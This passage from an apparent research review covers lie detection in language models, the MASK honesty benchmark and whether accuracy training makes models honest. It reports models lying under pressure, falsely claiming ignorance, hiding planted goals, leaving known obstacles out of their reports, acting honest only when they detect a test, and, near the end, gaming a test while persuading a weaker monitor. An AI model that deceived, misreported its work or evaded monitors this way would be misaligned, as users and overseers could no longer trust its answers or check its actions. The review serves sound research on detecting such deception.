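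von Klinski and colleagues dealt with this in much the same way as adding labelled rivals. They trained a new probe on simple facts and their negations, and on yes-or-no questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer. They labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct. The resulting probe was perfect on all three special tests, which isn't surprising because they had chosen the training data to remove these false cues. The results on the characters are better evidence, and there its score never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models.

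Other false cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt.

These scores measure lying only if a lie is defined as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, even though it is expressing the character's belief. von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety, because a user gets the same false information either way. Cooney and colleagues instead allow that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case the statement isn't a lie.

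If a lie detector judges statements by the model's own beliefs, it would flag every spell in a story about a wizard, which someone who asked for the story doesn't want. But if only the character's beliefs count, a model could avoid blame by playing someone who doesn't know the answer. Checking more directly whether the model has the answer would help catch false claims of ignorance.

### Catching a false "I don't know"

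Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect lies from a model's activations. They first compared the activations when the model played people who deny what they know with those when it played honest people. On Llama, the resulting direction flagged 88% of the lies in the knowledge-report dataset but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting the words of a denial.

They then built what they call a knowledge direction. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same reply, "I do not know the answer", and recorded the activations. They did this again with a slightly different denial, and computed

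v = (average for answerable questions) − (average for unanswerable questions).

Both groups contain the same replies, so the wording can't produce the difference. The training examples also contain no lies that the model chose to tell.

The fairest test compares lies with honest denials that have the same wording. Some directions will separate two groups by chance, so Al Zami and colleagues also tried 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

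| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction works on Mistral and Llama, barely passes on Qwen, and fails on Gemma, though Gemma's test had only 34 lies. On Gemma, the replies shared only their opening sentence.

A signal of whether a model knows the answer is the clearest case of one signal serving both hallucination research and lie detection. Developers who want fewer invented answers need to know when a model lacks the answer so that it can abstain, and auditors need to know when a model that claims ignorance has the answer. In the lighthouse example, a strong signal that the model knows the year would make "I don't know" suspicious, while a weak signal would suggest that a confident "1817" is a guess.

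The signal is still far from a usable lie detector. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, it catches only 21% of Llama's lies. Among 1,000 replies that include 20 lies, it would catch about four of the lies and wrongly flag about ten honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues tested five other detectors in the same way, and the best result on any of the four models was 47% of lies caught.

Other evidence for the direction is mixed. The lies and honest denials answer different questions, so the score may partly reflect the questions' topics. An ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well on Llama's identical denials, with an AUROC of 0.779. On models trained to hide the user's gender, the direction narrowly beat the random directions in Llama but scored 0.440 in Mistral. It also ranked Gemma's lies backwards when the model was told to deceive.

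The knowledge direction estimates whether a model has an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tries to identify that answer by adapting a police technique. Investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. For the lighthouse, you might offer the model 1817, 1854, 1871 and 1880.

Dingeto builds a probe from questions the model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to hide the answer. The average difference between the activations for the right and wrong options gives a direction, and the probe scores each option of a new question along it. In eight models told to answer wrongly, the probe picked the correct option with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy on questions they could otherwise answer. On questions they couldn't answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

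To flag concealment, Dingeto compares the highest-scoring option with the one the model chose:

D = (highest score) − (score of the model's answer).

If 1871 scores 2.1 and the model answers 1817, which scores 0.4, the difference D is 1.7, and the model may be hiding something. On three models altered to hide or block what they knew, D separated concealed answers from unknown ones with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89. The probe could also distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. When developers had used training to remove knowledge, the probe's accuracy fell to about its level on questions the model had never been able to answer.

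This version of the test needs an unaltered copy of the model. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise which option it recognises can defeat the method.

### Are trained liars really lying?

Many tests of lie detectors use model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to lie. But a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly denying. These tests may therefore mark a detector wrong when it correctly classifies a model as not lying, or mark it right when it has detected something other than lying.

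The best earlier example was Cywiński and colleagues' model that hides the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues gave it tasks in which gender matters but nobody asks about it. The model was supposed to treat the user as female, but it treated the user as male 23% of the time.

They then trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One claims not to know the user's gender but uses the feminine "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The Qwen 3.6 versions acted on the belief in 78% of such unfamiliar tasks. This behavior is better evidence of what the models believe than a denial the researchers trained into them, though it isn't proof.

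Cooney and colleagues compared these models trained to lie with models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
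| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The third detector checks for a pattern in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a reply. The two probes still rank many trained lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations doesn't separate the two well. A better threshold would help, though choosing one might require labelled lies.

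An AI judge that could read the models' reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This kind of bias is hard to avoid, because researchers must detect what a model believes before they can show that it is lying. They can therefore test lie detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

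### One detector or several?

Natarajan and colleagues doubt that one probe can catch every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes using pairs of instructions and found that the wording of the pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

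The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one set of known facts that models misreport under pressure, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697. These gains are probably overstated, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the specialised probes after seeing the test results. A company that already knows which kind of lie worries it most could still benefit from a probe built to detect it.

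*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It finds that some truth directions in models work across many subjects, while others work only in particular ones. A broadly trained probe can therefore work well on familiar kinds of lies but miss a new kind. The narrower directions were better for changing what a model wrote, so a general probe may be more useful for monitoring a model than for correcting it.

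*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single broad detector. Its dataset contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, mostly ones in which the text itself shows whether a reply is false. For example, a conversation may contain an honest or dishonest answer, followed by the question "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. All four combinations appear, so a probe can't reliably classify the second answer just by detecting whether the first was honest.

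Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads many tokens and several layers at once. They tested it on two models that deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

That result alone could be misleading, because two models can differ in ways unrelated to lying. But in another test, the probes also distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in the hidden-goal setting, where Cooney and colleagues' detectors did poorly. This weakens the case that lie detection needs a separate probe for every kind of lie, and suggests that the earlier probes had too little variety in their training data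 or read too small a part of the model.

Researchers planted the hidden goals, and most of the training conversations were artificial. But almost none of those conversations came from the models being tested, so a developer may not need to catch a model lying before training a probe to detect its lies.

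## Can a model become more accurate without becoming more honest?

A developer can raise a model's test scores by teaching it more facts and still not know whether the model says what it believes. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark measures accuracy and honesty separately on the same examples.

### How MASK catches a lie

MASK has 1,500 examples, most of them about a fact that anyone can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each includes a pressure prompt, in which a person has written a realistic situation that makes the truth inconvenient. For the Port Ansel lighthouse, the prompt might make the model a press officer for the tourist board, which has just printed 10,000 leaflets with the wrong year. A journalist then asks when the lighthouse entered service. The test has four steps:

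1. **Apply the pressure.** The model answers the journalist. Call its statement S.
2. **Ask neutrally.** Without the press-officer role, the researchers ask for the year three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B.
3. **Extract the answers.** A second language model reduces each reply to a value or to "no clear answer". A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a clear answer.
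4. **Compare.** A program checks B against the truth to measure accuracy, and S against B to measure honesty.

| Neutral answers | Answer to the journalist | Accurate belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871, 1871, 1871 | 1871 | Yes | Honest |
| 1871, 1871, 1871 | 1817 | Yes | Lie |
| 1817, 1817, 1817 | 1817 | No | Honest |
| 1871, 1871, 1871 | "Do visit our gift shop" | Yes | Evasive |
| 1871, 1817, 1854 | 1817 | No clear belief | Not counted as a lie |

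The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model lied. Evasive replies and examples where the model has no belief therefore count as much toward the score as honest replies.

The researchers excluded obvious fiction, silly requests, and prompts that presented new evidence for the false claim, since such evidence could reasonably change a model's belief. In some examples the system prompt privately gives the model the true fact, so the researchers don't have to ask what it believes.

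For MASK, Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly deceive somebody, such as a press statement or a grant proposal, rather than checking whether the model intends to mislead anyone. The person deceived isn't always the user. When a model writes disinformation on request, the people it might deceive are the ones who read it later. Some of what MASK counts as lying is therefore closer to helping a person lie.

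The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it answered and asked whether its answer was true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had marked as honest or lies. This level of agreement is good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

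### Knowledge rises with scale, honesty doesn't

In the original tests, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Their accuracy scores were much closer together, at 72.5%, 78.6% and 82.2% respectively. Even Claude made a clearly honest statement in only 47.6% of examples.

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, so models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

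Part of that second figure comes from how the score works, since a model with no belief can't lie. The Qwen2.5 family is a good example of this because its models come in many sizes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lies, as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
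| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

The smallest model has an honesty score of about 85%, far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73%, mostly because it seldom has a belief to contradict. But the last column leaves out cases where the model has no belief, and lies still become more common as the models grow. Some of the small models' apparent lies could be noise, since a model that answered a yes-or-no question from the journalist at random would contradict its own belief half the time.

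Ren and colleagues made a similar correction across all their models by removing the examples in which a model had no belief. The correlation weakened but stayed negative. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the correlation disappeared. So there is strong evidence that training bigger models on more text didn't make them more honest, but fairly weak evidence that it made them less honest.

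Post-training seems to matter more. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lied in 43.5% of examples and the 405-billion version in 28.0%, although their accuracy was within two points. But the larger model also made fewer clearly honest statements (21.6%, compared with 27.1%), because it more often avoided the question or had no stable belief. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lies fell from 33.4% to 26.6% and honest statements rose from 27.7% to 47.6%, while accuracy rose by only two points.

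### Newer scores

Later models can score much higher on honesty. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on 500 unpublished examples, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it reasoned before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, DeepSeek's R1 about the same, and Mistral Medium 3 43%. All of these models are capable, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores.

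Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first, although it had learned the same facts either way. Extra reasoning doesn't help every model, though. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 50% at its lowest reasoning setting and 47% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

There are two reasons to discount the top scores a little. First, Scale Labs reports that evasive replies and missing beliefs account for roughly 25 to 35% of each model's examples. If that holds for the leader, it made an honest statement in perhaps 61 to 71% of examples, not 96%. Second, the people who wrote the pressure prompts tested them against seven models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and kept the ones that worked. Newer models have an advantage because the prompts weren't designed to defeat them.

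### What happened to TruthfulQA

Before MASK, developers often used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test honesty. When it came out, larger models did worse on it because they had absorbed more of the misconceptions people repeat. Gains in general ability therefore didn't seem to be enough for a model to do well on it.

Larger models at first scored worse on TruthfulQA, but *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and others, found that this trend had reversed among still larger models. A developer could then improve its score just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety. They point to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which described honesty tests as checking whether the model gave accurate and factual information. A model could pass those tests by knowing more, even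 if it would still lie when pressured.

Later factual tests partly avoid this problem. AA-Omniscience, for instance, measures how much a model knows separately from how often it guesses wrongly instead of abstaining. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Fable 5, the model came first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. This is an advance on TruthfulQA because more knowledge no longer improves every score.

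But neither number measures what the model believes, so AA-Omniscience counts a lie as a hallucination and a false "I don't know" as an abstention. MASK doesn't test for hallucinations, as *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* makes clear, so a model could do well on it and still often invent citations. A developer who wants to measure both hallucination and dishonesty needs both kinds of test.

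### Reading the system cards

The leading companies do now run both. A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks when it releases or announces the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has separate sections for factual hallucinations and for MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6:

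| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions answered correctly | 41% | 60.1% | +19.1 points |
| MASK honesty | 90.3% | 95.4% | +5.1 points |

Accuracy and honesty rose together here. If Anthropic used the standard honesty score, lies fell from 9.7% of examples to 4.6%. The extra knowledge doesn't necessarily explain the drop, though, because Anthropic had trained the model for honesty as well as for fewer hallucinations. The table is what we would expect if each kind of training had worked separately.

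Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model from the same company, moved the other way. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that on factual questions without web search, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. It is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies when a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows to be false, provided it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

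The share of right answers rose while honesty fell, which is the clearest example from a current model of accuracy improving without honesty. The extra right answers came at least partly from the model's greater willingness to answer, since its score after subtracting wrong answers was slightly lower than Mythos 5's. The example still holds, because a developer who counted only right answers would have seen an improvement.

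OpenAI's system cards also cover hallucination and deception separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations but puts its tests of deception, including one with a broken search tool, under alignment. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, has a section called "Blocker Deception", where blockers are obstacles that stop a model from finishing its work. According to the card's overview, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work.

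MASK counts only false statements, so it would miss a misleading omission. Suppose an agent can't open one of five files, analyses the other four, and writes "Here are the results of the analysis". Nothing in that sentence is false, but the user may assume that the agent read all five files. Better factual knowledge wouldn't have helped, since the agent already knew which file it had left out.

Mowshowitz also relays that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. This is a particular problem for honesty scores, because a model that recognises a test can choose to be honest only during the test. Accuracy scores are less affected, because the model still has to know a fact such as the poverty rate to get it right.

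### More honest without knowing more

Honesty can also improve while knowledge stays the same. Ren and colleagues put the same instruction before each pressure prompt, telling the model to respond in a way that is "honest and truthful". The instruction contained no facts the model could use in its answers, but it raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of the 13-billion version by 8.8%.

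They also trained small additions to the models' earlier layers that push later activations away from those a dishonest prompt produces and towards those an honest one produces. The gains were 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger one. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, and both models are old, but the gains show that some of the lying depended on something other than what the models knew.

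A model's honesty may depend on something close to a preference. Researchers had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, including honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 even when the analysis included examples where the model had no clear belief. A correlation across models can't show that the preference causes the honesty, since the same training could produce both.

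Greater honesty doesn't fix ignorance. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to "confess" to intentional safety violations. Yona and colleagues report that this ability didn't carry over to hallucinations, and they attribute this to the discrimination gap.

### Does training on false answers teach dishonesty?

If accuracy and honesty were closely linked, training a model on wrong answers should make it less honest elsewhere, and training it on right answers should make it more honest. In 2026, two researchers tested this with a task in which models often seem to know more than they say. A language model can usually guess a writer's gender from enough of their writing, but when asked directly, it may reply that it has no personal information about the writer.

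The researchers took 400 posts from a collection of blogs that records each writer's gender. They told Qwen 2.5 32B to identify the writer's gender and cite evidence from the text. It had to commit to one answer, because a hedged answer wouldn't be false. The model was wrong 29% of the time. In some of these cases, its answer contradicted its reasoning. For example, it noted that a post's humour suggested a male writer, then concluded "female".

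They used the replies to make two pairs of training sets:

| Pair | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Replies with the right answer | Replies with the wrong answer |
| Overwritten | The 284 replies with the right answer | The same 284 replies, with only the final answer reversed |

The overwritten pair is the cleaner comparison because its two versions have identical reasoning. If the false version makes a model less honest, the reversed answers must be the cause. In the filtered pair, the wrong replies might also differ in style or come from harder posts.

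After the training, the researchers looked for changes on tasks unrelated to blogs. Their tests included MASK, TruthfulQA, questions with false premises, a test of flattery, and the 90 questions on censored Chinese subjects that Casademunt and colleagues collected. For the censored subjects, another model judged how often the replies adopted the Chinese Communist Party's framing or deflected the question, and how many of the documented facts they included.

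Training on true answers had almost the same effect as training on false ones. All four versions adopted the party's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the untrained model, so the training was clearly strong enough to change them. But the versions trained on false answers did no worse on framing or deflection than those trained on true ones. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, showed the same pattern. Switching to reinforcement learning didn't help, and neither did training the model to prefer one answer of each pair over the other.

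This result also matters for accuracy training, because models trained on right answers became no more honest about Tiananmen Square than models trained on wrong ones.

A model that learns "female" for a post by a man may have learned a wrong fact, since nothing in the example suggests a lie, so the researchers looked for falsehoods that contradicted what the model represented. They sampled 16 answers to each post and had another model rate how persuasive each argument was, ignoring whether its conclusion was correct. They kept 34 responses that were persuasive and wrong. They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. The probe recovered the writer's true gender for 74% of these wrong responses.

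Training on such examples had a weak effect. Of the four versions compared, the one trained on falsehoods that appeared to be told knowingly was the most dishonest about censored subjects, and it was the only version in the project to adopt the party's framing more often. Its results on MASK did not change. The researchers also explicitly told the model that it was playing a deceiver who knew the truth, but this had no consistent effect.

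The small sample limits this part of the experiment. A score of 74% on 34 cases means 25 correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 85%. The probe almost certainly did better than chance, but this result doesn't establish how often the model "knew". In the other nine cases there is no sign that it did, so the training examples mixed apparent lies with ordinary mistakes. A few dozen examples may also be too few to change a model's general behaviour, so the lack of change on MASK doesn't rule out an effect from training on thousands.

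Even the 25 successes may not be lies. The researchers trained the probe with the true genders, so it may rely on clues that the model ignores. The model might also have started with the right impression and then argued itself out of it, which people do without lying. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a gap between a model's activations and its answers isn't enough to teach general dishonesty. It provides little evidence about training that repeatedly rewards a model for successfully hiding something. Other experiments have found that narrow training on bad behaviour can make a model misbehave much more widely.

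### When accuracy training should help

The two ways of raising a test score are easy to separate on paper. For yes-or-no questions, let b be the share on which the model's belief is right, and ℓ the chance that it states the opposite of its belief. If it lies equally often about right and wrong beliefs, the share of true answers is

a = b(1 − ℓ) + (1 − b)ℓ.

| Model | b | ℓ | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
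| Before training | 0.90 | 0.20 | 74% |
| Learns the missing facts | 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Stops lying | 0.90 | 0 | 90% |
| Learns the missing facts and lies more | 1.00 | 0.25 | 75% |

Every change in the table makes the model more accurate, but only one makes it more honest.

Rewarding true answers should reduce lying when the model already believes the right answer but has some reason to say something else during training, because the reward then favours the answer that matches its belief. Training on MASK-like situations would meet this condition. If the model playing the tourist board's press officer knows the year is 1871, and gets a point for "1871" and none for "1817", the easiest way to get the point is to stop lying about the year.

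In most accuracy training, developers ask plain questions that give the model no reason to lie, and most of the errors they correct come from ignorance or poor recall. This training raises b but provides no signal for changing ℓ. Retrieval has the same limitation, since a document that contains the right year doesn't remove the tourist board's instructions. More knowledge can even increase the total number of lies, as it seems to have done in the Qwen2.5 models, because a model that learns a fact can then contradict it.

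Accuracy training can also reward lying directly if the answer key contains errors, such as ones copied from a tourist leaflet. If the key were consistently wrong about some subject, training would reward the model for saying what its graders think, even when it knows better.

Even with a correct key and real pressure, the honesty has to carry over to situations outside the training. The blog experiment gives little reason to expect this from training on right answers alone. The results from the censored Chinese models are more encouraging. Fine-tuning one of them on general examples of honest behaviour made it much more forthcoming about censored subjects, though those examples demonstrated honesty and not just correct answers.

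To test whether a more accurate model is also more honest, a developer can compare it with the old model using only facts that both know. If both always answer "1871" to a question in neutral conversations, new knowledge can't explain any difference in their answers to a journalist who asks the same question.

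## Does work on factual accuracy make dangerous AI less likely?

Most accuracy training does not discourage a model from lying, so better factual scores won't by themselves make a powerful AI system safe. Safety researchers might still learn things from the work that help with more dangerous systems, or might think false answers do enough damage to be worth fixing anyway. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to fix errors, so a safety researcher who joins in may add little.

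### Practice on today's models

Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, argued in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) that making language models truthful is good practice for making far more capable AI do what people intend. He was explaining the motivation for WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web for its answers. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models sometimes make statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when they should have been able to tell. Hilton calls these negligent falsehoods.
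2. A negligent falsehood is a failure of alignment, because the model was capable of avoiding it and its developers wanted it to.
3. Preventing such falsehoods raises many of the problems that stronger systems will raise. Human ratings stop being a good enough guide, rare failures matter, and the model must remain as useful as its competitors.
4. Methods and experience gained now should therefore help later, when failures could do much more harm.

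Hilton's tentative target was a model that avoids negligent falsehoods in 99.9% of its unhedged claims in ordinary use. The target also required that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the model be unable to get a negligent falsehood from it in ten messages. He thought reaching this target would take a lot of work but no fundamental insights.

A model that guesses 1817 for the Port Ansel lighthouse and states it as fact is negligent if it could have told that it was guessing. By the same definition, the SmartVault's reporter is negligent if the predictor represents the theft and the reporter still answers that the diamond is safe. So fully achieving Hilton's goal would include eliciting latent knowledge. The dispute is over whether progress on factual errors like the lighthouse date leads to progress on cases like the SmartVault.

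One reader of Hilton's post doubted its argument. He expected developers to get honest answers to more than 90% of human questions with obvious methods, then feel pressure to call alignment "98% solved", even though the remaining cases contain nearly all of the problem. Hilton replied that developers could search for tasks that make a model state negligent falsehoods and train it on those. The reader answered that this only adds labelled examples, which ordinary machine learning already does. Adding examples that people can label also won't expose a human simulator.

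Another reader compared the problem to raising children, since methods that get small children to believe in Santa Claus stop working when they grow up. Astral Codex Ten at first compared a researcher who worked on aligning GPT-3 to "a firefighter who specializes in birthday candles". The researcher studied questions that stronger models got wrong and weaker ones got right. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak model replied that the mirror is broken, while a stronger one predicted seven years of bad luck. This looks like a small version of the human simulator. But larger models later began to do better on such questions, so developers may have fixed the small version without learning how to solve the large one.

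Hilton acknowledged that the advantage he saw in this work depended on several conditions: transformative AI would be 10 to 40 years away, resemble modern deep learning and arrive gradually; alignment wouldn't need vastly more theory; and much of the risk would come from sources that nobody had described well. Counting from 2022, the first condition puts transformative AI in 2032 at the earliest. If powerful systems arrive sooner, practice will have less time to help.

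*Truthful AI* takes a different approach to safety, based on rules. It defines an AI "lie" as a falsehood that is actively selected for, so that no one has to establish what the model believes. It proposes holding AI to more precise standards of truthfulness than people, and raising those standards over time. One reader of *Truthful AI* objected that fact-checkers have enormous discretion over which statements to check, which experts to consult and how strictly to read a claim. This discretion is a serious problem when the claims are political, though a minor one for simple facts such as opening dates. Truthfulness standards also wouldn't help much with facts that the people enforcing them can't check.

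### What will customers pay for?

The argument against spending safety effort on accuracy is that models become more accurate as they become more capable, as *Safetywashing* found for TruthfulQA, and that companies can sell the improvement. If both are true, safety researchers who work on accuracy mostly do what companies would have done without them, and may also speed up AI development. By this argument, they would do better to study cases where a model has information its overseers can't check.

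Lawyers' experience is good evidence that customers have a reason to pay for accuracy. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, tracks court decisions about material invented by AI in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, so the list leaves out allegations alone and inventions that nobody caught. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his count at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the count had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill (2026). It grew by about five a day between those dates, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

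Individual cases can be expensive. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any court or tribunal in the country. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction used police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. The court fined the lawyer, but the error could also have harmed the client.

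Companies haven't solved hallucination despite commercial pressure to do so. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in legal research systems that use retrieval. Buyers may also prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and most benchmarks have rewarded guessing. Commercial demand could therefore leave some useful work on abstention and calibration undone.

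Hilton gave a similar reply to the objection that companies would do the work anyway. He thought a purely commercial version of WebGPT would have focused much less on human feedback, and that few people outside the alignment community would work on negligent falsehoods in the near future. His reply looks weaker now than in 2022, because OpenAI researchers have published a theory of why models guess, and Google's recent gains on AA-Omniscience came from giving fewer wrong answers.

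The market argument is most convincing on failures that customers don't notice. If a model invents a precedent, the opposing lawyers can look it up. But if a firm asks a model to find every document the firm must disclose, and the model leaves out one it has identified as relevant, the firm gets a slightly shorter list and may never find out.

A seller's expected loss from a type of failure is

f × d × L,

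where f is the number of failures a year, d is the chance that a customer notices each one, and L is what the seller loses when that happens. The harm to everyone doesn't depend on d in the same way. With made-up figures:

| | Invented citation | Concealed sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year (f) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance a customer notices (d) | 50% | 1% |
| Seller's loss if noticed (L) | $200 | $1 million |
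| Seller's expected loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm from each failure | $500 | $10 million |
| Total harm | $500,000 | $10 million |

Here the sabotage does 20 times as much harm as the citation errors, but the seller has 10 times as much reason to fix the citations. Audits and legal liability could narrow this difference in incentives by raising d or L.

Customers notice some dishonesty. A coding agent might see its tests fail and then report that the code runs, but its user will find out when the program crashes. Companies have good reason to fix that kind of lie, so the failures they neglect are the ones that stay hidden, whether they come from dishonesty or ignorance.

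### Would ordinary checks catch a lie?

Some people accept that hidden dishonesty would be bad but doubt that it deserves much separate effort. False answers already waste courts' time and could affect a murder appeal. They argue that today's models are capable and mostly do what people want, which makes the old fear of ruthless machines less credible. If a model occasionally lies, they expect the monitoring that companies build for reliability to catch it, especially if trusted models check the others.

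A contest in July 2026 provides some support. Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) invited teams to build lie detectors, and EleutherAI's entry led for most of the month (EleutherAI, 2026). Its main detector used a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to judge models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The trusted model first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then listed the factual claims in the reply and chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in the opposite order the second time.

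This detector had an average AUROC of 0.926 without access to the suspect model's activations or token probabilities, and a version with access reached 0.945. If most lies were like those in the contest, a company could catch many of them by having one model check another's facts.

EleutherAI told the judge to mark a reply as deceptive if it confidently stated even one false claim, which would include honest mistakes. The team says many of the contest's lies could be checked without understanding the model's goals.

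It also tested how a judge can recognise a false "I don't know". The test paired the same denial of knowledge with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. Three judges still told the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, at about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. This works for trivia, but it fails when the model being judged knows something the judge doesn't.

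The deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI built models to show other ways that such checks can fail, and describes them in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). One model judges safety accurately on nearly all transcripts but approves its own transcripts when they contain help with biological weapons. Another writes code that passes only the one test it has seen, and justifies this well enough to persuade a weaker monitor that had been warned about the trick. The researchers trained these models to misbehave, so the examples show only that such failures are possible.

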